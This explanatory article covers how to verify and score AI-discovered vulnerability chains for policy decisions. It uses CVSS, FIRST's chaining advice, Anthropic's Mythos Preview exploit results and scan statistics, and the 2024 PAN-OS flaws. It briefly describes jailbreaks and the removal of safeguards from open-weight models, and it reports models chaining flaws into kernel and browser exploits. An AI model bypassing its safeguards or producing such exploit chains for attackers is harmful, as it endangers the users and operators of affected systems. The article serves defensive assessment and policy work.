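# Scoring the severity of AI-discovered vulnerability chains for policy decisions

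## What a vulnerability chain is and what a severity score is for

A vulnerability chain is a sequence of two or more software or hardware flaws in which each flaw gives an attacker what they need to use the next. A severity score is a number or grade for how much damage a flaw or chain allows. Security teams have used these scores since the mid-2000s, mostly to decide what to repair first, and in 2026 officials began using them in policy decisions. AI models, specifically large language models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, can now find flaws and link them into working attacks. The United States acted on evidence of this ability when it restricted two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026.

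### Flaws, exploits and chains

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. That means someone can use it to read or alter data without permission, or to stop a service from working. An exploit is the code or procedure for doing so. A vulnerability can exist in a program for decades before anyone writes an exploit for it.

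In *Google*, a news report on that company's threat research, Greig (2026) defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it. An n-day is a vulnerability that the maker has already patched and disclosed, but that attackers can still exploit against anyone who has not installed the patch. Security writers also use "zero-day" loosely for any flaw unknown to the maker, even if no one has exploited it. Announcements that an AI model has found zero-days usually use the term this way.

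In a hypothetical example of how flaws combine, a company runs a server to which its customers upload documents. A flaw in the upload page lets anyone on the internet run commands on the server by sending a malformed file. Those commands run under the upload service's limited account, which has access to a few folders and little else. A second flaw, in the server's operating system, lets anyone with a limited account become the administrator. A stranger cannot use the second flaw alone because they have no account on the server. But if they first use the upload flaw to gain access to the limited account, they can then use the second flaw to take full control of the server and steal or alter every document on it.

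Fixing either flaw breaks this chain, but the other remains dangerous. An attacker could use the account flaw just as effectively after getting in with a stolen password or by some other route that nobody has found yet.

People chained vulnerabilities long before AI models could. CISA (2020), the US cyber defence agency, warned with the FBI that skilled, persistent intruders were combining vulnerabilities to attack government networks and election organisations. It called chaining a commonly used tactic. Some intruders got into election support systems, though CISA had no evidence that they had compromised the integrity of election data.

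Chains fit awkwardly into the public record of vulnerabilities. The CVE Program gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifier, called a CVE, so that people can be sure they mean the same flaw. The organisations that issue CVEs, many of them software makers, should give separate ones to flaws that a maker could fix independently. The upload flaw and the account flaw would therefore get one CVE each, and the scheme doesn't provide another for the chain. Anyone who looked up the case would find two entries, perhaps with no mention that the flaws together give full control. A chain that a model found last week may have no entries at all, because CVEs are for flaws that someone has disclosed or expects to disclose.

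The word "chain" also has a narrower technical sense. MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, part of a catalogue of common programming and design mistakes, defines a chain as a sequence of weaknesses in which one directly creates the conditions for another. In the standard example, a miscalculated number (an integer overflow) makes a program reserve too little memory and then write past the end of it (a buffer overflow). The CVE Program's rules give nearly the same example and count it as one vulnerability, since the second error occurs only when the first does. So a chain in MITRE's sense can fall within a single CVE. The chains that matter for policy link separate vulnerabilities, as on the invented server.

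Each link in a chain can look trivial on its own. In *Vulnerability Prioritization Is Broken*, Stephens recounts testing a web application and finding three bugs in an afternoon. One let an attacker make the server send requests to internal addresses, one leaked the names of internal machines, and the third was a cloud role with more permissions than it needed. Rated separately, they were medium, low and informational. Together they gave Stephens credentials for the client's cloud environment, and the final report listed them as one critical finding. The excessive cloud permissions would probably never have received a CVE, because the CVE program's rules advise against counting well-understood configuration changes by authorised users as vulnerabilities. A record built only from CVEs would then have lacked a link that the attack needed.

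### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how bad the result would be if someone used the flaw or the chain. Likelihood is the chance that someone will use it within a stated period. Risk combines the two for a particular setting, and most decisions depend on it.

Suppose a hospital and a software laboratory both run the invented server. The severity is the same for both, since a stranger who completes the chain gets full control. But the hospital's server faces the internet and holds patient records, while the laboratory's is behind a firewall and holds test files. If the hospital has a 5% chance of an attack in the coming year and would lose $10 million in one, its expected loss is $500,000. If the laboratory has a 0.1% chance and would lose $20,000, its expected loss is $20. Nobody has figures this precise in practice, but the example shows how two systems with the same severity score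 can have risks that differ by a factor of 25,000.

The organisations that publish severity scores caution against treating them as measures of risk. The most widely used system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates technical severity from 0 to 10 and belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit organisation. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score reflects only the intrinsic features of a vulnerability, under a reasonable worst case, and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. The US National Vulnerability Database, which has long added scores to published CVEs, also states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

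Attackers exploit few recorded vulnerabilities. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported in November that the security firm VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%. For AI-discovered flaws, the figure was 1% in July, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). Both numbers could rise as attackers catch up with recent disclosures, so they are weak evidence about any particular new flaw. Still, they are a strong reason not to read a high severity score as a forecast of exploitation.

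### Scoring a flaw, a chain or a model

An assessor can score the account flaw, the chain it completes, or the AI model that found the chain. Much confusion comes from scoring one of these and drawing conclusions about another. The account flaw is a property of an operating system, while the chain is a property of a particular combination of software and stops working when someone patches a link. The model is a general tool, and it is worrying because of what it would let people do to other systems, most of which the assessor has never examined.

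Developers use safeguards to block harmful help from their models. They train the models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and reserve some versions for approved users. A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards. If a developer has published a model for anyone to download (an open-weight model), people can also remove its safeguards by training it further.

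A bypass of a model's safeguards can be scored in its own right, and its severity depends on what the model will do without them. But an AI model can also find a chain without a bypass. Much of the AI-driven search for flaws in 2026 was defensive work that the developers had invited, and a chain found through such work is not evidence that a safeguard failed.

A severe chain also does not, by itself, show that the model behind it is dangerous. If another model or a competent human tester would have found the same chain, withdrawing the first model does little to hinder attackers. A trial described in CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* is direct evidence that this can happen. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, built an automated testing system from publicly available models. Several AI agents, each assigned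 to a different class of flaw, worked on real applications and shared what they learned. The system consistently found real, exploitable vulnerabilities and could link findings of different classes. CERT-EU did this before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that drew most of the attention in spring 2026. However, specialists built the system, so the trial does not show what a novice could do with the same models, and CERT-EU did not report how many chains the system found or how severe they were.

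Comparisons on a fixed task provide more evidence about a model than any single chain can. CERT-EU cites a comparison that Anthropic ran using known flaws in the part of Firefox that executes JavaScript. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times in several hundred attempts, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, did so twice. The flaws were equally severe for both models, so the difference in results has to come from the models. By the same logic, a chain of modest severity could be worrying evidence about a model, for instance if someone with no training obtained it in an hour through a bypass that anybody could copy.

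### What changed in 2026

AI discovery changed the volume of known flaws, the speed at which attackers use them, and the skill that chaining requires. Greig, citing Google's figures, reported that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. VulnCheck's count for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, and another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Greig also describes how quickly attackers used CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust software that an AI research agent had found autonomously. One group was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven. Chaining is harder to count, but CERT-EU considers the newest models particularly dangerous because they can work out multi-step attack paths that used to require deep specialist knowledge. Stephens, who attacks systems professionally,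 says chaining used to take so much skilled time that attackers saved it for valuable targets.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth in CVEs to AI-assisted search. According to the Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, part of the longer rise happened because the CVE Program has allowed more organisations to issue identifiers. That change cannot explain all of the growth, because Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, looked only at notable organisations and only at flaws of high or critical severity, and still found about 1,300 disclosures in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. No single developer's own programme accounts for the growth either. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs up to 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total.

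The number of exploited flaws can also rise while the rate of exploitation stays the same. If the rate was 1.4% in both years, the number rose from roughly 670 to 1,400. Google's analysts, who count more narrowly, found 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

### Who uses the scores

Maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, use severity to decide which reports to handle first and whether a fix can wait for the next regular release. They receive more reports than they can handle. The cURL project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, closed its reward scheme for bug reports in January 2026 after a surge of AI-generated submissions. Simon, Silverstein and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, note that Mythos Preview had found an estimated 6,202 high-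 or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, of which maintainers were confirmed to have dealt with 97 by 22 May. Part of that gap exists because Anthropic has been slow to disclose the flaws. Even so, when thousands of reports are all rated high or critical, the ratings give maintainers little help in deciding which to handle first.

Companies that run the software decide which patches to install first and how much disruption to accept in order to patch faster. Their usual patch cycle is 30 to 60 days. Stephens, writing for a company that sells help with prioritizing patches, complains that most teams work down a list sorted by the basic severity score, which leaves the individual vulnerabilities in a chain far down the list. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, likewise recommends that companies supplement the score with data on exploitation, which machines are exposed,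 and what the business would lose.

National agencies decide which flaws and chains to warn the public about and which to list as known to be exploited. AI developers use evidence about exploits and chains to decide who gets access to a model. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release and gave access to twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations for defensive work. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its risk framework, and later offered a specialised successor only to verified defenders.

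Regulators have the widest range of decisions, and not all of them depend on severity. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to notify the authorities of an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours, whatever its severity score. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers would share new models before release so that officials could assess the models' cyber capabilities. Restricting a model that people already use is a more serious step, and an authority considering it needs to know how severe the chain is, whether it works, and how much of it the attacker got from the model.

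## Checking that the chain is real before scoring it

A severity score is valid only if the flaws exist and do what the report claims. Someone could enter values for an imaginary chain into a CVSS calculator and get a score above 9. AI models make this a practical problem, because a model's wrong report can be as well written as a correct one. CERT-EU warns that models can invent vulnerabilities and misjudge severity, and that checking their output is still slow even when discovery is fast.

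### Six checks

The assessor starts by reproducing each flaw separately, on the software version named in the report. This is fairly easy for memory errors. A tool such as AddressSanitizer watches a program run and stops it when it reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, so an invented flaw won't trigger it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of the model, that they sent 112 such bugs to Firefox and all were genuine. Logic flaws are harder to confirm. If a login page lets someone in without a password, nothing crashes, and a person has to work out what the page was meant to do.

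Reproducing a crash also doesn't show that an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic grades crashes from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control over what the program does next). When run once on each of about 7,000 entry points to open-source software, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at grades 1 and 2 and reached grade 5 on ten targets.

Next, the assessor tests whether each flaw supplies what the next one requires. On the invented document server, both flaws could be real and the chain could still fail, for instance if the operating system bars the upload service's account from using the feature that contains the account flaw. It helps to write down what the attacker has before and after each step.

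*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) separates exploit primitives, the individual abilities that a flaw gives an attacker, from the complete attack chains built from them. A common error is to report a complete chain after proving only a primitive. Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart on shared hardware. The flaw let one customer's machine write into the host's memory. Carlini and colleagues thought it could conceivably form part of a chain, but the model never produced a working exploit. Calling this an escape from the virtual machine would therefore overstate the finding, because the evidence shows only a primitive.

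The chain then has to run from start to finish on a current installation with default settings. Links that work separately can fail in sequence, perhaps because the first crashes a process that the second needs. The assessor should record the number of attempts and how many succeeded, since a chain that works once in fifty tries may alert defenders long before it succeeds.

Testers often switch off protections while developing an exploit, and the result may not carry over to the real product. Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits, for example, worked against the JavaScript engine running on its own but did not take over the full browser. Carlini and colleagues described two Linux exploits in detail, both of which need a networking permission that most hardened machines disable. They disclosed this limitation and said they were reporting exploits of similar complexity that need no special permission.

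Running the chain can also raise a severity estimate. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers. Anthropic's researchers might have dismissed it after reading the source code, because FreeBSD has a standard protection against that kind of error. The model's working exploit showed that the protection did not cover the affected code.

A chain that works may be reachable on few real systems or none. A library may contain a flawed function that no application calls, or a server may have a flawed feature that hardly anyone turns on. Maintainers also reject some reports because the attack falls outside the project's threat model, meaning the set of attacks the project commits to resisting. The assessor needs to know which settings the chain requires and roughly how many exposed systems have them.

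To check novelty, the assessor searches CVE records, the project's change history and the finder's own earlier reports. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck found 18 flaws in Anthropic's public records that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them (Garrity 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). He also describes an OpenSSL case in which another company, AISLE, had supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report (Garrity 2026, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). An old flaw can still hurt people who haven't installed the patch, so novelty has little bearing on severity. Novelty matters more for judging the model, which might have learned a published exploit from its training data.

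Finally, the assessor needs the complete log of prompts and outputs to see how much a human guided the model. In one of Anthropic's tests, people supplied 100 known Linux flaws, the model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit those succeeded without further help. The model also exploited the FreeBSD flaw with no human intervention after the initial request, whereas the older Opus 4.6 had needed human guidance. Human guidance doesn't change the damage to a victim, but a chain that an expert assembled from a model's suggestions is much weaker evidence about what the model would do for a novice.

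### The ladder of evidence

What an assessor can claim about a chain depends on how far the testing has gone.

| Level of evidence | What someone has done | What one can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified report | A model has described the flaws and how they connect | There is something to check |
| Reproduced flaws | A person, or a tool outside the model's control, has triggered each flaw separately | The flaws exist in the tested version |
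| Tested links | Someone has shown that each flaw supplies what the next requires | The flaws fit together, and a working chain is plausible |
| Full run under relaxed conditions | The finder has run the whole chain with protections off or with unusual permissions | The chain works under those conditions |
| Full run on a default installation | The finder has run the whole chain on a current version with its protections on | The chain works on the product as shipped, if one trusts the finder; any severity score is provisional |
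| Outside reproduction | People with no stake in the result have repeated the run from the written report | The chain is real, and its score can support a public decision |

A chain can reach the level of "outside reproduction" and still be old, rarely reachable or mostly a human's work, so the assessor should report those findings next to the level. Outside reviewers may also not be fully independent. Anthropic pays six security firms to review its models' findings, so the firms are independent of the model but not of the company. An authority considering action against a developer, or a developer contesting it, would want testers whom neither side pays.

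Finders often keep the details of a chain secret until a patch exists. In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a short fingerprint computed from its text. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the text includes the description, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the severity ratings and a fingerprint of the demonstration code. Once Anthropic releases the text, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text existed when Anthropic published the hash and hasn't changed since. The text could still be wrong, so a hash doesn't move a chain up the ladder.

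### Where Mythos Preview's chains stand

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview had linked two, three or sometimes four flaws into a working exploit for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux hides where it keeps its data in memory, so an attacker who can use one flaw to write to memory needs another that reveals where to write. The chains gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

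All of them required an existing account on the machine. The model also found Linux flaws that a stranger could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any into a working exploit, because the kernel's layered defences stopped it. An assessor who saw only the list of remotely triggerable flaws would have badly overestimated the result.

Mythos Preview wrote a web browser exploit that linked four flaws and escaped two sandboxes, which the browser and the operating system use to confine untrusted code. For several browsers, it found and linked the initial flaws without help. Anthropic's researchers then worked with the model to make the results more severe. In one case, this produced a web page that let an attacker write to the core of a visitor's operating system. An assessment should therefore record the unaided work separately from the final chain, because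 only the unaided work supports a claim about autonomy.

Carlini and colleagues state that these exploits ran on fully hardened systems with all defences enabled. That puts the chains at the level of a full run on a default installation, though Anthropic both found the chains and witnessed the runs. When the Linux maintainers patch one of the flaws, they confirm that flaw, but the evidence that the whole chain works is still Anthropic's account. That account has some weight, because it is hard to be mistaken about whether a program gives you control of a computer. For this reason, the researchers were very confident that their two published Linux exploits worked, but they were less confident that they had explained them correctly. Even if a chain is kept secret, an authority can have its own testers reproduce it in private.

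### The open-source scan of May 2026

Alongside Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave the first results, and a public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) brings them up to 2 November. The November figures include findings by other Claude models. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model has produced, before anyone checks it.

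| | May, rated high or critical by the model | May, all severities | November, all severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,587 | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | about 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without outside review | 175 | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

The figure of 1,587 is the number of flaws that the model rated high or critical and that reviewers judged real, whatever severity the reviewers gave them. The reviewers confirmed a high or critical rating for only 1,094. Writers have often misread the larger figure. Aspen Digital, a technology policy group, described it as the number of confirmed high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities.

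Dividing by the wrong total produces worse errors. Reviewers examined 1,752 candidates that the model had rated high or critical and found that 1,587 of them, or 90.6%, were real. Dividing 1,587 by all 23,019 candidates would wrongly suggest that 93% were false, when most had not been reviewed. Reviewers had examined only 28% of the candidates rated high or critical and, according to the May totals, about 150 of the nearly 17,000 rated lower. Anthropic projected from this review that the scan had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. The projection holds only if the unreviewed candidates resemble the reviewed ones, which Anthropic did not choose at random, since it sends the most severe findings to reviewers first.

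Even a 90.6% rate of real findings would be less reassuring for chains. If errors were independent, all the flaws in an unverified four-link chain would be real about 67% of the time (0.906 to the fourth power), and the links might still not fit together. The errors may well not be independent, because one misunderstanding of a program can spoil several findings, but a chain that nobody has run is still less reliable than a single finding.

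A fair patch rate counts only the flaws that maintainers had been told about. By 22 May, they had patched 75 of about 530 such flaws rated high or critical, or 14%. Many of the reports were less than 90 days old at the time, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Simon and colleagues compare 97 patches with 6,202 serious flaws, but those 97 patches cover flaws of every severity. Across all severities, the patched share rose from 6% in May to 12% in November.

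VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 entries marked as fixed in the ledger that accompanies the dashboard. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) puts the number reported but not marked as fixed at 4,866. The dashboard lists 629 patches, nearly three times the ledger's 217. Part of the gap may be due to delay, because Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches and withholds most details until a disclosure period ends. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that neither record includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco make quietly in their own products.

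VulnCheck also counted about 1,654 duplicates, up from two in September. Anthropic's ledger marks a finding as a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The model reported one flaw twice, which inflates the count of findings. These duplicates don't support VulnCheck's interpretation that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

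VulnCheck has a stronger case when it questions the 94.2% of reviewed findings that Anthropic counted as true positives in November. That figure includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws in code that attackers can't normally reach. It measures the share of findings that are real bugs, but a reader could easily mistake it for the share that matter. The security writer Bruce Schneier (Schneier 2026, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*) objected in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust its totals while withholding the details. Anthropic has a sound reason for withholding them, because details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, but outsiders still can't check most of the figures.

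### How well the models' severity ratings hold up

The earliest evidence on the model's severity ratings was favourable. Carlini and colleagues had expert contractors review 198 of the model's reports. The contractors matched the model's severity rating exactly in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. The researchers cautiously extrapolated that, if this agreement held, they had over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

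In the larger review, reviewers confirmed the severity of 69% of the 1,587 real flaws that the model had rated high or critical by May, and rated the rest lower. Garrity's September analysis compared the model's ratings with the maintainers' for findings that both had rated. The model rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

The three comparisons involve different findings and judges, so they don't show that the model got worse. The contractors in April may have seen an unusually clear-cut set. Maintainers know how people use their software, which is a reason to trust their lower ratings, though some might also prefer their project to look safe. Garrity suspects that the model was working from a generic instruction to rate severity and might do better with expert guidance. Outsiders can't test this because the ledger gives only labels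 such as "high", not the CVSS metrics that would show which judgement was too severe.

A difference of one level can separate medium from high, and many organisations set their deadlines at that boundary. An assessor should therefore treat a model's own rating as part of the unverified report and score the chain afresh. These figures all concern single flaws, so they do not measure how well a model rates the combined effect of several.

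### Findings that no human has checked

By November, roughly 28,000 of Anthropic's candidates had neither gone through outside review nor reached a maintainer. The best clue to how good such findings are comes from OSS Scanner, which sends the model's reports to participating projects without human review. Anthropic introduced the service in October because human review could not keep up (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026).

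The cURL project joined, and on 5 November it received a single email claiming 45 vulnerabilities. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the model had rated one as medium severity and 44 as low, and that each came with material for reproducing it. Four days later, VulnCheck reported that cURL had published 34 of the claims, of which it had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. cURL had therefore confirmed about a quarter of the claims with a verdict. An earlier batch of five findings from Mythos Preview had contained one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false positives.

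These results probably understate how the model does elsewhere, because cURL's code has had years of close scrutiny and the model rated nearly all the claims as minor. A rejected claim also isn't necessarily made up, since the model can describe a bug correctly and still be wrong that an attacker could use it. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that cURL's label for rejected claims covers real bugs with no security effect, or with an effect too small to count as low severity. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he considers AI-assisted reports typically accurate, if too wordy.

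Since 26 October, cURL has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, so outsiders can check its verdicts. The project will reassess a rejected claim if someone makes a convincing case.

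## Scoring the severity of a chain with CVSS

Once a chain has run on a default installation, an assessor can score it. CVSS is the usual choice because software makers, national databases and most security teams already use it. But FIRST designed it for single flaws and gives only about a page of advice on chains. Two careful assessors can follow that advice and score the same chain differently, one as High and the other as Critical.

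### The base metrics

An assessor scores a flaw by choosing a value for each base metric. Version 4.0, released in November 2023, has eleven base metrics. Version 3.1, from 2019, has eight, and many records still use its scores. The table gives the version 4.0 values and the numerical weights that version 3.1 assigns to the equivalent values.

| Metric | What the assessor judges | Values in version 4.0 | Weights in version 3.1 |
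|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Where the attacker must be | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | 0.85, 0.62, 0.55, 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether the attacker must defeat built-in defences | Low, High | 0.77, 0.44 |
| Attack Requirements (AT) | Whether the attack depends on conditions such as winning a race between two processes | None, Present | No such metric |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, Low, High | 0.85, 0.62, 0.27 (Low is 0.68 and High is 0.5 if the scope changes) |
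| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person must do something | None, Passive, Active | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | Damage to the system that contains the flaw | High, Low, None for each | 0.56, 0.22, 0 |
| The same three for subsequent systems | Damage to other systems | High, Low, None for each | A single metric, Scope (S) |

Scope in version 3.1 is Changed when the damage crosses a security boundary, for example when an attacker breaks out of a sandbox, and Unchanged otherwise. Assessors write their choices as a vector, a string such as AV:N/AC:L/PR:N, which means the attack works over a network, has low complexity and needs no privileges. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

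Some of the definitions matter a great deal for AI-discovered chains. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the version 4.0 specification, requires assessors to assume that the attacker knows the flaw perfectly, and they need not consider how it was found. A flaw therefore gets the same score whether a model found it in an hour or an expert found it in a year. Attack Complexity excludes the time and number of attempts an attack takes, and Privileges Required excludes how the attacker obtained those privileges. The impact metrics cover only what the attacker gains, so an exploit that lets someone alter a file they could already read has an impact only on integrity.

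### How version 4.0 turns a vector into a score

Version 4.0 allows about 15 million vectors when its optional metrics for threats and local conditions are included, far too many for experts to rank. FIRST's working group sorted them into 270 sets of roughly equal severity, called MacroVectors, based on each vector's level in several groups of related metrics. For access, a vector is at the top level if the attack works over a network with no privileges and no help from a user. It is at the bottom level if it meets none of those three conditions, or if the attacker must touch the machine. The 270 sets come from multiplying three levels for access, two for complexity and requirements, five for damage to the vulnerable system (weighted by how much that damage matters to its owner), three for damage to other systems, and three for how far exploitation has progressed.

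Experts then compared the sets in pairs and judged which was more severe. The working group treated each comparison as a match and ranked the sets with Elo, the algorithm used to rank chess players. Five of the group's more than 30 members marked where they thought the boundaries between Low, Medium, High and Critical should fall, and the group averaged their answers. Finally, a clustering algorithm assigned the sets in each band to the scores available in that band, giving sets with similar Elo points the same score.

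A calculator scores a vector by looking up the score of its MacroVector, the set of vectors it belongs to. The most severe vectors in the set get the full score, and the others get slightly less. For each group of metrics, the calculator works out how far down the set the vector lies, as a fraction, and multiplies that by the difference in score between this set and the next one down. It then subtracts the average of these products from the full score. Suppose a vector lies halfway down on access, where the next set scores 1.6 points lower, and at the top on the three other groups that count. The products are 0.8, 0, 0 and 0, so the vector scores 0.2 less than the top of its set.

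If nobody fills in the optional metrics, the calculator uses the worst-case value for each, so a base score can come from only 36 of the 270 sets.

### The version 3.1 formula

Anyone can calculate a version 3.1 score by hand. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* give the steps, which for a flaw with unchanged scope are:

- Damage = 1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)
- Impact = 6.42 × Damage
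- Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction
- Score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

If the scope changes, Impact becomes 7.52 × (Damage − 0.029) − 3.25 × (Damage − 0.02)^15, and the calculator multiplies the sum of Impact and Exploitability by 1.08 before applying the cap. A flaw with no impact scores 0.

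The constants in the CVSS base score equation have no meaning of their own. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) recounts how the working group labelled a set of real flaws by severity and hired mathematicians to find an equation that reproduced the labels. The specification does not explain why one term is raised to the 15th power.

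### FIRST's advice on chains

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* gives advice on scoring chains but warns that it is "not a formal metric". The version 4.0 guide repeats both. To score a chain, the analyst combines the least restrictive exploitability with the greatest impact. The analyst must identify the flaws in the chain and should list each one's score beside the chain's. They may also describe conditions the chain needs, or general types of flaw that often supply a missing link.

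FIRST illustrates this with two flaws. Flaw A gives anyone with an ordinary account on a machine full control of it. Flaw B lets a stranger run code over the network and do minor damage, but only if a local user does something to complete the attack. For flaw A, Damage is 1 − 0.44³, or 0.915, so Impact is 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or 1.83. The sum is 7.71, which CVSS rounds up to 7.8.

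| | Values chosen (complexity is Low and scope Unchanged throughout) | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw A | Local, privileges Low, interaction None, all three impacts High | 5.87 | 1.83 | 7.8 High |
| Flaw B | Network, privileges None, interaction Required, all three impacts Low | 3.37 | 2.84 | 6.3 Medium |
| B then A, as in the guide | Network, privileges None, interaction Required, all three impacts High | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.8 High |
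| B then A, choosing metric by metric | Network, privileges None, interaction None, all three impacts High | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.8 Critical |

The combination makes sense because flaw B lets the attacker run code as a local user, which flaw A requires. But "least restrictive" could apply to a flaw's exploitability metrics as a whole or to each metric separately. Flaw A needs no user interaction, so an assessor who takes the least restrictive value of each metric will drop the interaction that flaw B needs, which raises the score from 8.8 to 9.8.

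The guide's example keeps the interaction, but its wording doesn't settle which reading is correct. In version 3.1, FIRST refers to the "Exploitability sub-score metrics", which suggests taking all of those values from the same flaw. The version 4.0 guide leaves out "sub-score", which makes the metric-by-metric reading more natural. Under version 4.0, the two readings give scores of 8.7 and 9.3, again one High and one Critical.

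The guide's example is right and the metric-by-metric reading is wrong, because the attack fails unless the user acts. In the invented document server from the first section, the upload flaw requires no user interaction and would score 7.3, the account flaw would score 7.8, and the chain would score 9.8. The metric-by-metric reading also gives the guide's chain 9.8, even though that chain is harder to exploit.

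Taking one flaw's values as a whole can also mislead. Suppose one flaw lets a product's administrator switch on a hidden network service, and another lets anyone who can reach the service take over the machine. The second flaw has the least restrictive values, so the chain would score 9.8. But the attacker must start as an administrator, and a vector that records this scores 7.2. A safer rule is to keep every requirement that no earlier link supplies. In the guide's example, flaw B supplies the local access and the account, but nothing supplies the user's action, so the rule gives 8.8, the same as the guide. An assessor who uses this rule should say so, since it goes beyond FIRST's advice.

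The score also depends on what the assessor has proved. FIRST tells analysts to count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve. In one of its examples, a web server reveals the administrator's password to a stranger. The leak scores 7.5, for loss of confidentiality alone, because nobody has shown that the stranger can reach a place to log in. If a tester finds a reachable login page and uses the password to take control of the server, the chain scores 9.8.

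### The Palo Alto firewall flaws of 2024

In November 2024, attackers were exploiting two flaws in PAN-OS, the software that runs Palo Alto Networks' firewalls. CVE-2024-0012, a login bypass, gives administrator access to anyone who can reach the firewall's management page. CVE-2024-9474, a root flaw, lets an administrator act as root, the account with unrestricted control of the operating system. Palo Alto Networks warned in *CVE-2024-0012 PAN-OS* that an attacker could use the login bypass to exploit flaws like the root flaw. The security firm Tenable inferred in *CVE-2024-0012, CVE-2024-9474* that attackers may have chained the two. SecurityWeek reported that the number of management pages exposed to the internet fell from 11,000 to about 6,600 in a week, and that CISA added both flaws to its list of flaws known to be exploited.

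The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE gives the flaws' scores under both versions of CVSS in *CVE-2024-0012* (2024) and *CVE-2024-9474* (2024). The scores for the chain follow from FIRST's method.

| | Version 4.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Login bypass (CVE-2024-0012) | 9.3 Critical | 9.8 Critical |
| Root flaw (CVE-2024-9474) | 6.9 Medium | 7.2 High |
| Chain | 9.3 Critical | 9.8 Critical |

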